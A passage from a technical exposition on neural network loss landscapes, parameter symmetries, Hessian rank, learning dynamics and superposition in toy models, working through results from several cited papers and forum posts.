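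A different reply is that training doesn't reach the sharp minima that Dinh and colleagues construct. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, prove that the sharpness of a linear network's minima has a lower bound but no upper bound. In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², which equals 2 + (a − b)² because ab = 1, so it is never below 2 but can be arbitrarily large. The sum of the eigenvalues is also a² + b², so rescaling can't make it arbitrarily small here, although *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* states that it can. With L weights in a row and the same target, the lower bound is L. Marion and Chizat's figures are twice as large because their loss lacks the factor ½.

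They also prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, ends close to the floor if the weights start small. The two-weight network shows why. Gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab),

so a² and b² grow equally fast and a² − b² never changes. At (2, 0.5) this difference is 3.75, so to end there the first weight must start at 1.94 or more. Unless they start at exactly a = −b, which leads to the saddle at (0, 0), small starting weights end near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the sharpness is close to 2 in both places. Ordinary gradient descent has a further restriction, since it can't normally settle where the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.5 rules out (2, 0.5) but allows (1, 1). In Marion and Chizat's experiments, larger starting weights led to sharper minima until the sharpness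 levelled off at that limit.

This explains which minima training finds, but not why they generalise. Marion and Chizat's theorem covers regression with more examples than inputs, where all the minima compute the same function and so generalise equally well. When minima compute different functions, the evidence that flatness helps is mixed. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, flat minima recover the true function exactly in several models, including networks with one layer of squared neurons. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that flatness provably implies generalisation in some two-layer ReLU networks, but that in others some of the flattest solutions fail to generalise. In some of those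 other networks, algorithms that minimise sharpness still found solutions that generalise, so something other than flatness must have been responsible.

The objection therefore applies to comparing the raw curvatures of two networks. We can still compare two functions by the flattest weights that compute each of them, though Wen and colleagues' counterexamples show that the function with the flatter weights isn't always better.

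### Learning one direction at a time

The second layer also changes the order in which a network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this for linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal mean squares. The correlations between inputs and outputs then split into independent pairs, each consisting of an input direction, an output direction and a strength s. If the starting weights are aligned with these pairs, each pair behaves like a separate two-weight network with target sx. When a = b, the product u = ab follows

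du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final value after a time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), so the network learns strong pairs first. For example, if two pairs have strengths of 4 and 1 and both products start at 0.001, the strong pair is half learned at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. By the time the strong pair is 99% learned, the weak one has reached only 2% of its target.

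A single layer trained on the same data would not learn the pairs in sequence. Its loss has the same curvature in every direction, so at any moment it has learned the same fraction of every pair. The two models can represent the same functions, but in the two-layer network each weight's gradient is proportional to the matching weight in the other layer, so learning is slow while both are small. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, and the loss there curves downwards most steeply for the strongest pair.

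When the starting weights are random, the pairs also compete for hidden neurons, which slightly delays learning. Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 input patterns whose outputs had a tree-like structure. The formula gave a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for networks of tanh neurons, though they warn that the tanh result probably depends on the problem.

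Whitened inputs have no correlations, so this solution leaves out overlap between features as functions. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) adds a simple form of this overlap. Its inputs have variance σ² in every direction except one dominant direction, where the variance is (1 + ρ)σ². The target is a weighted sum of the inputs with weight vector β of length 1, and A is the component of β along the dominant direction.

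Training has two phases. During the first, the weights grow along the direction most correlated with the target, following the same S-shaped curve as in Saxe and colleagues' solution. In one simulation, with 30 inputs, ρ = 20, A = 0.3 and σ² = 1, that direction lies almost entirely along the dominant direction, although most of β lies in other directions. By their equations, the loss should fall by about 70% during this phase. The network then has nearly the right weight along the dominant direction but only about a twentieth of the weight it needs in the other directions.

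In the second phase, the weights turn sharply and grow along a perpendicular direction until they match β. How fast they grow depends on the variance of the inputs along this direction, which is 1.4 in the example, compared with 20.6 along the first. This phase occurs only because the inputs' components along the two directions are correlated. There is no second phase if the data have no dominant direction, or if β is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the dominant direction.

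Linear regression would also fit the dominant direction first, because the curvature there is 21 times higher. The second layer adds the initial plateau and the sudden drop after it.

Watanabe and colleagues also calculate the error on new data when there are γ times as many inputs as examples, with γ above 1. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and training from small weights ends near the shortest of them. Their derivation gives a mean squared error of

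σ²(1 − 1/γ)[1 − A² + A²(1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ/γ)²].

With three inputs per example and no dominant direction, the error is 67% of the target's variance. With ρ = 20, it is 9% if A = 0.5 and 67% if A = 0. The drop to 9% is mostly due to the target's variance, which is six times larger when the target depends on the dominant direction. The error itself falls only from 0.67 to 0.56 when σ² = 1, and it would rise slightly with ρ below 3.

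This part of the result is essentially about linear regression, since the two-layer network matters only because it ends near the shortest solution. The analysis of the phases assumes unlimited data, whereas the error formula assumes fewer examples than inputs. Watanabe and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

### Squared neurons

A layer of neurons that square their input has a larger symmetry. If the columns of a matrix W are the neurons' weight vectors and the output is the sum of the squares, then

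f(x) = xᵀW Wᵀx.

Replacing W by WR, where R is any rotation, leaves WWᵀ unchanged, so the output is the same on every input. For example, if two neurons compute x₁ and x₂, the sum of their squares is x₁² + x₂². Rotating them by 45 degrees gives neurons that compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The sum of their squares is still x₁² + x₂², but neither neuron now matches a single input. A penalty on the sum of squared weights doesn't favour either version, because rotation leaves that sum unchanged. Neurons in such a network therefore need not match single features, and a researcher who inspects them one by one may be looking at patterns that come only from the starting weights.

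Rotation also preserves distances in weight space, so every rotated copy has the same curvatures. The objection of Dinh and colleagues therefore does not apply here. This network also cannot be rescaled without changing its output, because it has no outgoing weights that could compensate for a longer weight vector.

Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, studied how such a network learns. They trained a "student" network with p squared neurons to copy a "teacher" network with p\* squared neurons. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the inputs are random N-dimensional vectors, and training uses each example only once. Both networks average over their neurons rather than summing, which doesn't affect the symmetry.

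The student's weight vectors first adjust their lengths without turning towards the teacher's. The error then stays on a plateau while the inner products between student and teacher weight vectors grow exponentially from tiny random values. This growth happens independently for each student neuron, so extra neurons help only slightly, by making it more likely that one starts out well aligned. With a learning rate proportional to p, the time scale of the growth depends on the teacher's size, not the student's.

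If the student has at least as many neurons (p) as the teacher (p\*), it eventually learns the teacher's function exactly, but it can't recover the teacher's individual neurons. The solutions form a continuous surface with pp\* − p\*(p\* + 1)/2 dimensions. With three neurons in each network, it has three dimensions, one for each independent way of rotating the neurons among themselves. With six student neurons and three teacher neurons, it has twelve.

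Training ends at the point on this surface closest to the starting weights. Bocchi and colleagues derive this from a quantity that stays constant during training, like a² − b² in the two-weight network. Similarly, gradient descent in linear regression ends at the solution closest to the starting weights, because it never moves the weights along a flat direction.

Bocchi and colleagues also counted the Hessian's zero eigenvalues at these solutions. With six student neurons, three teacher neurons and 10,000 inputs, their formulas give 29,997 positive eigenvalues and 30,003 zeros. Only twelve of the zeros belong to directions along the surface of solutions. The other 29,991 exist because the student has more neurons than it needs. In effect, three of its neurons are unused, and each can start to respond to an input direction that the teacher ignores. A step of length s that does this changes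 the output by an amount proportional to s², so the loss grows as s⁴ and its second derivative is zero even though the direction isn't flat. They present this as an example of how extra neurons widen minima, which is fair if the number of zeros isn't taken as the number of exact symmetries.

### Unchanged on every input, or only on the training data

Rescaling and rotation leave the function unchanged on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, attributes much of the freedom in networks' weights to symmetries like these. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sorts them into three classes: those that networks generally have, such as reordering and rescaling neurons; those that appear with any activation function when a network has more neurons than it needs; and those that also require the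 activation function to have a particular algebraic property. Other weight changes preserve the training outputs but alter the function on new inputs, as in the earlier regression fitted to the single example (1, 1). The Hessian of the training loss has a zero eigenvalue in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

In linear networks one can count each kind exactly. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived the number of non-zero eigenvalues, or rank, of the Hessian. Suppose the training inputs span r dimensions, the network has K outputs, and q is the smallest of r, K and the widths of the hidden layers. If the weight matrices have the highest rank that their shapes allow, the g gᵀ term in the Hessian has rank

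q(r + K − q).

When the network fits its targets exactly, this is the rank of the whole Hessian. For the two-weight network it equals 1, as expected.

A linear network with 10 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 3 outputs has 650 weights. If the training inputs span all ten dimensions, the Hessian of the loss has rank 30 after an exact fit, which is the number of entries in the 3-by-10 matrix that the network computes. The other 620 directions leave the function unchanged on every input, at least to first order. If the training inputs span only six dimensions, the rank falls to 18 and the number of zero eigenvalues rises to 632. The additional twelve directions change the function only on inputs outside the six dimensions that training covered.

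More examples can eliminate those twelve zeros but not the 620 that come from the second layer. Those 620 remain even where Sagun and colleagues' count of weights and examples does not guarantee any zeros.

Many of the 620 appear only once the network fits its data. At the start of training, the residuals are large and the residual term in the Hessian adds curvature. With that term included, Singh and colleagues' formula gives the full Hessian a rank of 321 for the same network. They proved an upper bound slightly above the formula's value, and the formula matched the measured rank exactly in their experiments, which computed every eigenvalue for networks trained on shrunken images.

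Nonlinear networks have many tiny eigenvalues where linear ones have zeros. In experiments, the linear formulas still predicted well how many eigenvalues lie near zero for ReLU and tanh networks, but this has not been proved. For networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons, Singh and colleagues proved under mild conditions that an exact minimum has at least one zero eigenvalue for each active neuron, which is as many as rescaling alone would produce.

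Bushnaq and colleagues name three causes of free directions inside a network. The first is dependence between a layer's activations, as in the linear case. The second is dependence between the gradients passed back to a layer, so some combined change to the layer's inputs has no first-order effect on the output for any training example. In the extreme case of a ReLU neuron that never fires in training, the incoming weights can change freely until the neuron starts to fire. The third is synchronisation, where several ReLU neurons fire on exactly the same training examples. These neurons act like a small linear layer on the training data, so mixing them and undoing the mixture in the next layer doesn't change the output on that data, as long as they keep firing together.

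Synchronised neurons can allow weight changes that preserve the network's output on all inputs or only on the training set. Every neuron is synchronised with itself on all inputs, which gives the rescaling symmetry, and all the neurons in a linear layer are synchronised with each other on all inputs. Two different ReLU neurons may be synchronised only on the training set. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and both inputs are positive in every training example. Its weights can change without raising the loss until it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), because both functions equal x₁ + x₂ on the training data. But on the new input (2, −1), the output changes from 2 to 1.

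Bushnaq and colleagues consider this worry for dependent activations. They point out that weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, shrinks any weights that the training data do not constrain, so the network ignores variation absent from those data. This selects one of the many functions that fit the data, but not necessarily the right one. In the regression fitted to (1, 1) with target 1, weight decay gives weights of about ½ each, which predict about ½ for the input (1, 0), where the true answer could be anything.

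## More features than neurons with a linear readout

A linear network whose hidden layer is narrower than its input has to lose information. Suppose T features pass through D neurons, with D smaller than T, and a linear readout estimates every feature from those neurons. The network can give D features a neuron each and drop the rest, or put several features on one neuron. It can also store all T in superposition, along different hidden directions that are not all perpendicular.

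In a LessWrong post, Linda and Phil argue that squared error doesn't favour superposition, even though only superposition keeps every feature distinguishable. Linda ran into this problem while training networks with noisy inputs to hold more small circuits than they had neurons. The trained networks used close to the minimum number of neurons per circuit. Linda had expected a compromise, because spreading a circuit over many neurons makes it easier to tell from the others but also lets in more noise.

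The losses in this section all measure errors at the output, and none is the quadratic approximation. For simplicity, "the error" below means the squared error summed over the T outputs and averaged over examples, without the factor ½.

### Why squared error produces a tie

Suppose each input is a list of T numbers, with a 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others, and every feature is active equally often. A network that gives D features their own neurons reproduces those features exactly and outputs 0 for the rest. It makes an error of 1 whenever one of the remaining features is active, so its average error is (T − D)/T. If T/D features share each neuron instead, the readout can't distinguish between them, and its error is lowest when it outputs D/T for each of them. The average error is again (T − D)/T.

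Linda and Phil compared these codes with superposed ones. Random directions do worse if the readout uses one scale for all features. Their error for T features in D neurons is then about (T − 1)/(T + D − 1), which is 0.66 for 100 features in 50 neurons, against 0.5 for the other codes. The most symmetric arrangements have exactly the same error as the other codes. Three features at the corners of a triangle in two neurons have an error of 1/3, and four at the corners of a tetrahedron in three neurons have an error of 1/4. Linda and Phil suspected that, when one feature is active, all embeddings that use all the neurons have the same error with the best possible readout. Their only proof was by the language model Claude Opus, and they hadn't checked it closely enough to trust it.

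The following derivation settles the case of one active feature. Write E for the D-by-T matrix whose columns are the hidden directions, and U for the matrix of readout weights. When feature i is active, the output is column i of UE and the target is column i of the identity matrix I. The average error is therefore the sum of the squared entries of I − UE, divided by T. Each row of UE is a weighted sum of the rows of E, and a suitable U can produce any such sum. If E has rank D, its rows span a D-dimensional space, and the best U replaces each row of I with the nearest point in that space. UE is then the orthogonal projection P onto the space. The squared entries of I − P add up to T − D, so

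error = (T − D)/T

for every embedding of rank D.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use the same projection to study trained networks. The projection's i-th diagonal entry, hᵢ, is the leverage of feature i, the value the readout returns for that feature when it is active. The leverages always add up to D, and the error when feature i is active is 1 − hᵢ. The embedding therefore determines how the features divide the total error, but not how large the total is.

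With three features and two neurons, the network discards one direction in the space of feature values. If n is a unit vector in that direction, the error when feature i is active is nᵢ². Discarding (0, 0, 1) drops the third feature. Discarding (0, 1, −1)/√2 puts the second and third features on the same neuron. Discarding (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives the triangle, where the readout returns 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the others.

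| Code | Error when feature 1, 2 or 3 is active | Average squared error | Average fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third feature dropped | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second and third features on one neuron | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Triangle | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/27 |

Any direction n gives a minimum, so the minima form a two-dimensional family that includes both superposed and non-superposed codes. For general T and D, the family has D(T − D) dimensions, counting only distinct input–output functions. The minima have D² more dimensions in weight space, because the readout can undo any invertible mixing of the neurons, including a rotation. The network with three features has 12 weights, and its minima form a six-dimensional surface in weight space. Moving along four of those dimensions leaves every output unchanged, and moving along the other two changes the outputs but not the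 loss.

The exact fits in earlier sections had no flat directions of this second kind. Moving along such a direction lowers the error on some features and raises it on others by the same total amount. The outputs on the training examples change, so the g gᵀ term in the Hessian gives positive curvature, which the residual term cancels exactly. A network can therefore move from the triangle to a code that no longer represents one of the features at all, without the loss rising along the way.

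An even division of the error doesn't guarantee superposition either. If two neurons each carry two of four features, every feature has leverage ½, as in the most even superposed code, but the two features on the same neuron can't be told apart. Borobia and colleagues prove that such duplicated codes are also optimal by a common measure of interference. This measure rescales each feature's readout to return 1 for that feature, then takes the readout's mean squared response to the other features.

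### Other losses break the tie

Linda and Phil trained linear networks without biases on three, four and five features in two neurons, with one feature active at a time. They also trained on five features with two active at a time. The training set contained every allowed input. They tried four losses on each setup, with five runs per loss, and plotted the hidden directions.

Under squared error the plots had no consistent pattern, and pairs of directions often nearly coincided. The derivation predicts this, since nothing in the loss distinguishes the codes and the result depends on the starting weights. Some starting weights lead to superposition, so we can learn little about the loss from a single superposed network trained this way.

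The mean fourth power of the error, or L⁴ loss, gave a clear pattern when one feature was active. This is because the squared entries of the error matrix I − UE add up to at least T − D, and for a fixed total, the sum of the entries' fourth powers is smallest when all the entries have the same magnitude. The table shows that with three features, the triangle's L⁴ loss is one ninth that of the code that drops a feature. The sign of an error doesn't affect the L⁴ loss, so the loss kept the directions away from each other's negatives as well as from each other.

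Cross-entropy loss arguably produced superposition best, though it applies only when exactly one feature is active. This loss depends only on how the correct output compares with the others. If the hidden directions are spread around a circle, each output can be the largest for its own feature, and scaling up the weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The loss can't get arbitrarily close to zero if the network drops or duplicates a feature.

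The remaining loss, binary cross-entropy, treats each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction. It produced superposition with three features, but with four or five the network mostly represented two of them, along roughly perpendicular directions. Linda and Phil suggest that positive interference is especially harmful under this loss. The change comes after three features because the loss can approach zero only if every inactive feature's output is negative. Without biases, each hidden direction therefore needs a half-plane that contains it and none of the others, and at most three directions in a plane can satisfy this.

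These experiments are tiny, and Linda and Phil judged the plots by eye, but they regard the mathematics as their main evidence. Their general conclusion also has to take the type of readout into account. Elhage and colleagues found superposition in a network trained with squared error, but its outputs passed through a ReLU, which removes negative interference. Shi and colleagues show that when two sparse features share one neuron, a ReLU readout can recover nearly all of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half.

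### Two active features out of five

When only one feature is active at a time, the product of two different features is always zero. The features are then orthogonal as functions, and only their hidden directions can overlap. When two of the five features are active at a time, they also overlap as functions. Each feature is active in 2/5 of the examples and each pair in 1/10, so the matrix of average products, which was the Hessian in linear regression, has 0.4 on its diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere.

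The second-moment matrix has eigenvalue 0.8 in the all-ones direction, which raises every feature equally, and 0.3 in each of the four perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue is the error added by discarding its direction. With one active feature, all the eigenvalues equal 1/T, so every choice of directions gives the same error. With two active, the network minimizes the error by keeping the all-ones direction and any one other. The three discarded directions contribute 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the error.

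The tie is therefore only partly broken, and not in favour of superposition. Many codes still reach the minimum of 0.9, but their family has three dimensions instead of six. One of them puts three features on one neuron and two on the other, which makes features that share a neuron indistinguishable. Keeping one feature per neuron gives 1.08. The regular pentagon, the most symmetric superposed code, gives 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, the worst value for any embedding of rank 2. Its five hidden directions add up to zero, so it discards the all-ones direction.

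The all-ones direction carries no information here, because exactly two features are active in every example. An output bias could supply it without using a neuron. Nearly every embedding, including the pentagon and the code with one feature per neuron, would then tie again at an error of 0.6. Linda and Phil point out that a network without a bias can use a neuron to produce a constant, which hardly matters in a wide layer. With two neurons, it uses half the layer. Their experiments with two active features gave untidy results under all four losses.

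Linda and Phil list other gaps in their work. They treated random directions as representative of superposition, even though the triangle and tetrahedron do better. They also didn't find exact errors for the non-superposed codes with two active features or study inputs where the number of active features varies.

### A network that seemed to compute in superposition

The linear networks so far only store features. A harder question is whether a network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small network that appeared to do this. It has 100 inputs, most of them zero in any example and the rest spread between −1 and 1, and it has to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A fixed random embedding stores the inputs along 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional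 space. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space and adds its result back, and the transpose of the embedding maps the sum to the outputs. The connection that bypasses the neurons supplies the x, so the neurons should only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

A naive network would use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. Each ignored function adds 1/6 to the loss when its input is active, so the average loss per active feature is 0.0833. Jai, Sara and colleagues reported a loss of about 0.06 for the trained network in a longer forum version of the study described next. The trained network's weights treated all 100 inputs alike, as computation in superposition would require. But Braun and colleagues called the phenomenon "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than true superposition should.

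Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the embedding. Its directions are not quite perpendicular, so the connection that should carry each input x unchanged also adds small amounts of the other inputs. To correct this, the neurons have to compute

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M contains the errors to be cancelled. Bhagat and colleagues then trained a simpler network directly on this target, which let them change M at will.

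When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When they drew M at random with standard deviations from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell almost linearly as the standard deviation grew to about 0.03, then rose. They also took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level, which suggests that mixing doesn't just help training find a solution that would also work without it.

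It seems odd that an additional task should lower the loss. The linear calculation suggests a reason. Assume that one input is active, that M is symmetric with random entries of standard deviation σ, and that the first-layer weights are all non-negative, as most are in the trained network. Negative inputs then produce no output, and for positive inputs the network is linear with target I + M instead of I. If M is zero, all 100 directions matter equally, and keeping any 50 of them gives the naive loss. If M is not zero, the network can discard the 50 directions where M has negative eigenvalues, because the target is smaller there. The expected loss is roughly

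(0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²)/6,

which has a minimum of 0.063 at σ = 0.028. The embedding of Braun and colleagues has a σ of about 0.03, so the estimate is close to the 0.06 they obtained. It ignores whether non-negative weights can reach this solution exactly, so some of the agreement may be luck.

The weights support this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read and write lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues. They also built weights by hand from a factorisation of M, which beat the naive loss over a range of σ but did not match the trained network. This is one reason their title includes "probably". The naive loss of 0.0833 strictly applies only when M is zero, and they did not work out the baseline with mixing.

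Networks trained on dense inputs, with each input active at least a fifth of the time, instead beat the naive loss by computing about half the functions with one neuron each and giving the other outputs a roughly constant offset built from the active features. The code with one feature per neuron does the same in the example with two active features out of five, where the readout predicts each missing feature from the total of the features the code kept.

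### Training with higher powers of the error

In a comment on the forum version, Bushnaq suggested a loss that punishes large errors more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this on the same task in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the connection that caused the mixing, so the network had to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. On average, two inputs were active at a time. Any large improvement on the naive network would then have to come from sharing neurons.

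They measured how evenly the error was spread across the 100 functions by dividing the standard deviation of the errors by their mean. A network that computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the rest scores 1. Training with squared error gave 0.999. Training with the error raised to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 gave values between 0.028 and 0.046, so all the functions had nearly the same error. Under L⁴ loss, the naive network's loss was about 28 times that of the trained one. Adding a constant offset to the naive network's missing outputs lowered that ratio only to 26.

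The network trained with L⁴ loss gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond to it. Each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. The weights from a feature to its own neurons average 0.34, and those to the other neurons are slightly negative, so the ReLU outputs zero for the other neurons when the feature is active alone. To test whether the set of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was the largest.

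The trained readout is close to a scaled version of the best linear readout for squared error, from the derivation above. Substituting that readout raised the L⁴ loss by only 15%. A network described by only its codewords and three numbers had a loss 13% above the trained network's, and a code designed by hand to keep the overlaps between codewords small came within 12% of the trained network's loss. The choice of particular neurons therefore matters little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can't fully explain the variation among the larger weights, or why the trained readout does slightly better.

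Interference remains, and the network reduces it by making its outputs too small. When one input is active and positive, its output rises with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, which lowers the unwanted responses of the inactive outputs. A larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only its losses, not its codewords.

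Borobia and colleagues independently retrained networks on the task with 50 neurons and 100 features, using five networks for each loss. With squared error, leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, which is consistent with a network keeping some features and neglecting others. With L⁴ loss, every leverage was between 0.48 and 0.52. But similar leverages alone are weak evidence of learning, since a random code had nearly the same interference. In a larger set of runs, they asked how many features can be active together before a linear readout may fail to detect one. With 50 neurons, the limit was four for codes trained with L⁴ loss and three for random codes. On a continuous scale, the trained codes' advantage fell from 42% to 18% as the width grew from 50 to 400 neurons.

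Sharing neurons also increases squared error. With each input active 1% of the time, the networks that Borobia and colleagues trained with squared error had a mean squared error of 0.00083 per output, almost exactly the naive value. Those trained with L⁴ loss had 0.00119, or 43% more. Part of the gap arises because the L⁴ networks were trained to minimise a different loss, but hidden ReLUs probably also break the tie in favour of separate neurons. If inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 reach a shared neuron with equal weights, they cancel before the ReLU, and the neuron outputs 0 when one of the two functions should be 0.5. This cancellation can't happen in a neuron with only one input, which may be why squared error led consistently to the naive solution here but to no particular code in the linear networks.

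## More features than neurons with a ReLU readout

A linear readout gives a network no reason to prefer superposition under squared error. Adding a ReLU after the readout changes this, as Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network compresses T features into D neurons, with D smaller than T, and then tries to recover them. Let x be the list of feature values, and let the columns w₁, w₂, … of the matrix W be the hidden directions. The hidden layer and the output are

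h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it, so the readout has no weights of its own except the biases b. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training uses a practically unlimited supply of examples (the same network trained on a few examples is a later case). The loss is the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

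L = E[Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²].

Below, all features are equally important unless stated otherwise. "The error" again means the squared error summed over outputs and averaged over examples, without the factor of ½.

### What the ReLU changes

Consider the network without its ReLU and biases first, and suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and mean square 1. The loss then has two parts:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ Iᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

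The first part falls to zero as the hidden directions grow to length 1, so representing features lowers the loss. The second part is the penalty for interference, which is zero only if the hidden directions are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has neurons.

This agrees with the result for a linear readout, where overlapping the features only matches the loss from dropping one. With three features and two neurons, dropping one feature gives a loss of 1. Arranging the three hidden directions in a triangle gives a loss of 1.5 if each has length 1, and a loss of 1 if each has length √(2/3). If the features differ in importance, dropping the least important one is strictly better.

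Suppose that only feature i is active. Ignoring the bias, the output for another feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ xᵢ). If the inner product is negative, this output is 0, which is correct, so only positive interference raises the loss when a single feature is active. A negative bias can remove small positive interference, but it also lowers the output of the active feature.

When several features are active, negative interference also lowers the outputs of the active ones, and the ReLU can't correct that. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* splits the expected loss by the number of active features. If features are rare, inputs with zero or one active feature dominate the expected loss. Inputs with no active features add to the loss only if a bias is positive. With hidden directions of length 1 and no biases, training on inputs with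 one active feature becomes a packing problem, similar to placing electric charges on a sphere as far apart as possible.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three on/off features, each active independently with probability p. We assume that the hidden directions have length 1 and that represented features have no bias. There are three natural arrangements.

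In a triangle, the hidden directions are 120° apart and their inner products are −½. The network makes no error when one feature is active. With two active, each of their outputs is 1 − ½ = ½, for a total error of ½. With all three active, the interference cancels every output, for an error of 3. Since exactly two features are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, the average error is

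3p²(1 − p)/2 + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

In the second arrangement, two features point in opposite directions and the third is perpendicular to both. Errors occur only when both opposite features are active. The features then cancel, so both outputs are 0 and the error is 2, which makes the average error 2p².

The network can also drop one feature and store the other two without error. The best output for the dropped feature is then its average value, p, which a bias can supply. The error is the feature's variance, p(1 − p).

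| p | Triangle | Opposite pair and one separate feature | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.0200 | 0.0900 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.00020 | 0.00990 |

All three arrangements have the same loss at p = 1/3. The triangle is best below that value, and dropping a feature is best above it. When p is small, the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, the chance that the feature is active, while the loss from superposition is proportional to p², because errors occur only when two features are active at once.

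The exact threshold depends on what is predicted for the dropped feature and on whether lengths and biases are tuned. Shi and colleagues put it at ½ in a similar example with two features and one neuron, because they predict 0 for the dropped feature rather than its average. Biases matter even more. At p = 1/3, choosing the best length and bias lowers the triangle's error to 0.163 and the opposite pair's to 0.178, while dropping a feature still gives an error of 0.222. With this tuning, the opposite pair has a lower error than dropping a feature whenever p is below ½. A trained network can adjust both length and bias, so it should use superposition over a wider range of p than the table suggests.

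Shi and colleagues also describe a threshold that Scherlis and colleagues derived for a toy model with a quadratic objective. The threshold uses kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a centred feature divided by the square of its variance. In this model, features of intermediate importance share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. On/off features meet this condition when p is below about 0.21. Rare features have high kurtosis, so this result also links superposition to sparsity, though for a different network.

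Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison for two features and one neuron. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, giving it the whole neuron and storing it in the opposite direction to the other feature. According to their calculation, the boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement changes where two loss curves cross. Their calculation for three features leaves out the triangle arrangement, although larger trained networks did form triangles.

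In a comment on the paper that Shi and colleagues cite, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for two features, one neuron and no biases. When both features are important and often active, the network can also give them the same direction, with weights near 1/√2, and output their average for both.

### Why the linear readout gave a tie

The last column of the table also gives the error of the best linear readout with a bias for any embedding that uses both neurons. These embeddings tie, as they did earlier, because independent features with equal p have the same variance, p(1 − p), in every direction of feature space.

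The triangle's error therefore depends on the readout. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0099 with the best linear readout. With the same hidden directions and the ReLU readout, it is 0.00015, which is 65 times smaller. Linda and Phil's tie and the superposition that Elhage and colleagues found are both correct, and they differ because of the readout rather than squared error.

Sparsity also reduces the error of the ReLU readout but not that of the linear one. A linear readout of the triangle leaves a third of the features' variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout leaves about p/2 of it when p is small, or 0.5% at p = 0.01. A researcher who fits a linear readout to a network's hidden layer may therefore poorly recover a feature that the network's own nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

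The position of the ReLU matters too. The networks that neglected half of their 100 functions under squared error had ReLUs in the hidden layer and a linear readout, so nothing removed the interference that arose when the readout combined the neurons. Here the ReLU comes last and acts on that interference.

### Which weight changes are free

Suppose first that only one feature is ever active. The error is zero as long as the hidden directions have length 1 and all three angles between them are at least 90°. The angles add up to 360°, so two of them can vary independently. The allowed combinations form a triangular region, with the 120° arrangement at its centre and the three opposite-pair arrangements at its corners. A network can move from the centre to any corner without raising the loss.

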